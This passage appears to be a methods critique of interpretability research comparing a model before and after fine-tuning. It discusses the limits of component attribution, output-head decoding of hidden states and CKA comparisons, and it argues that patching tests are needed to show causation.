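The method finds the components that the tuned model needs for its task, but many of them may work just as they did before tuning, so a component it finds need not have caused any difference between the two models. Finding the cause would require copying hidden states or weights from one model into the other and checking whether the second model then behaves like the first.

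They also measured change through the output layer, by decoding the hidden states of every layer with the model's output head. Accuracy rose after fine-tuning, mostly in later layers. Full fine-tuning can change the output head too, so part of this rise could come from a better readout rather than better hidden states. Decoding both models' states with the same head would separate the two effects. Their direct comparison of the hidden states avoids this problem and also shows the largest changes near the end. But a large change in those layers is the least reliable guide to what the model needs for its task, so a drop in CKA there still needs to be followed up with a patching test.
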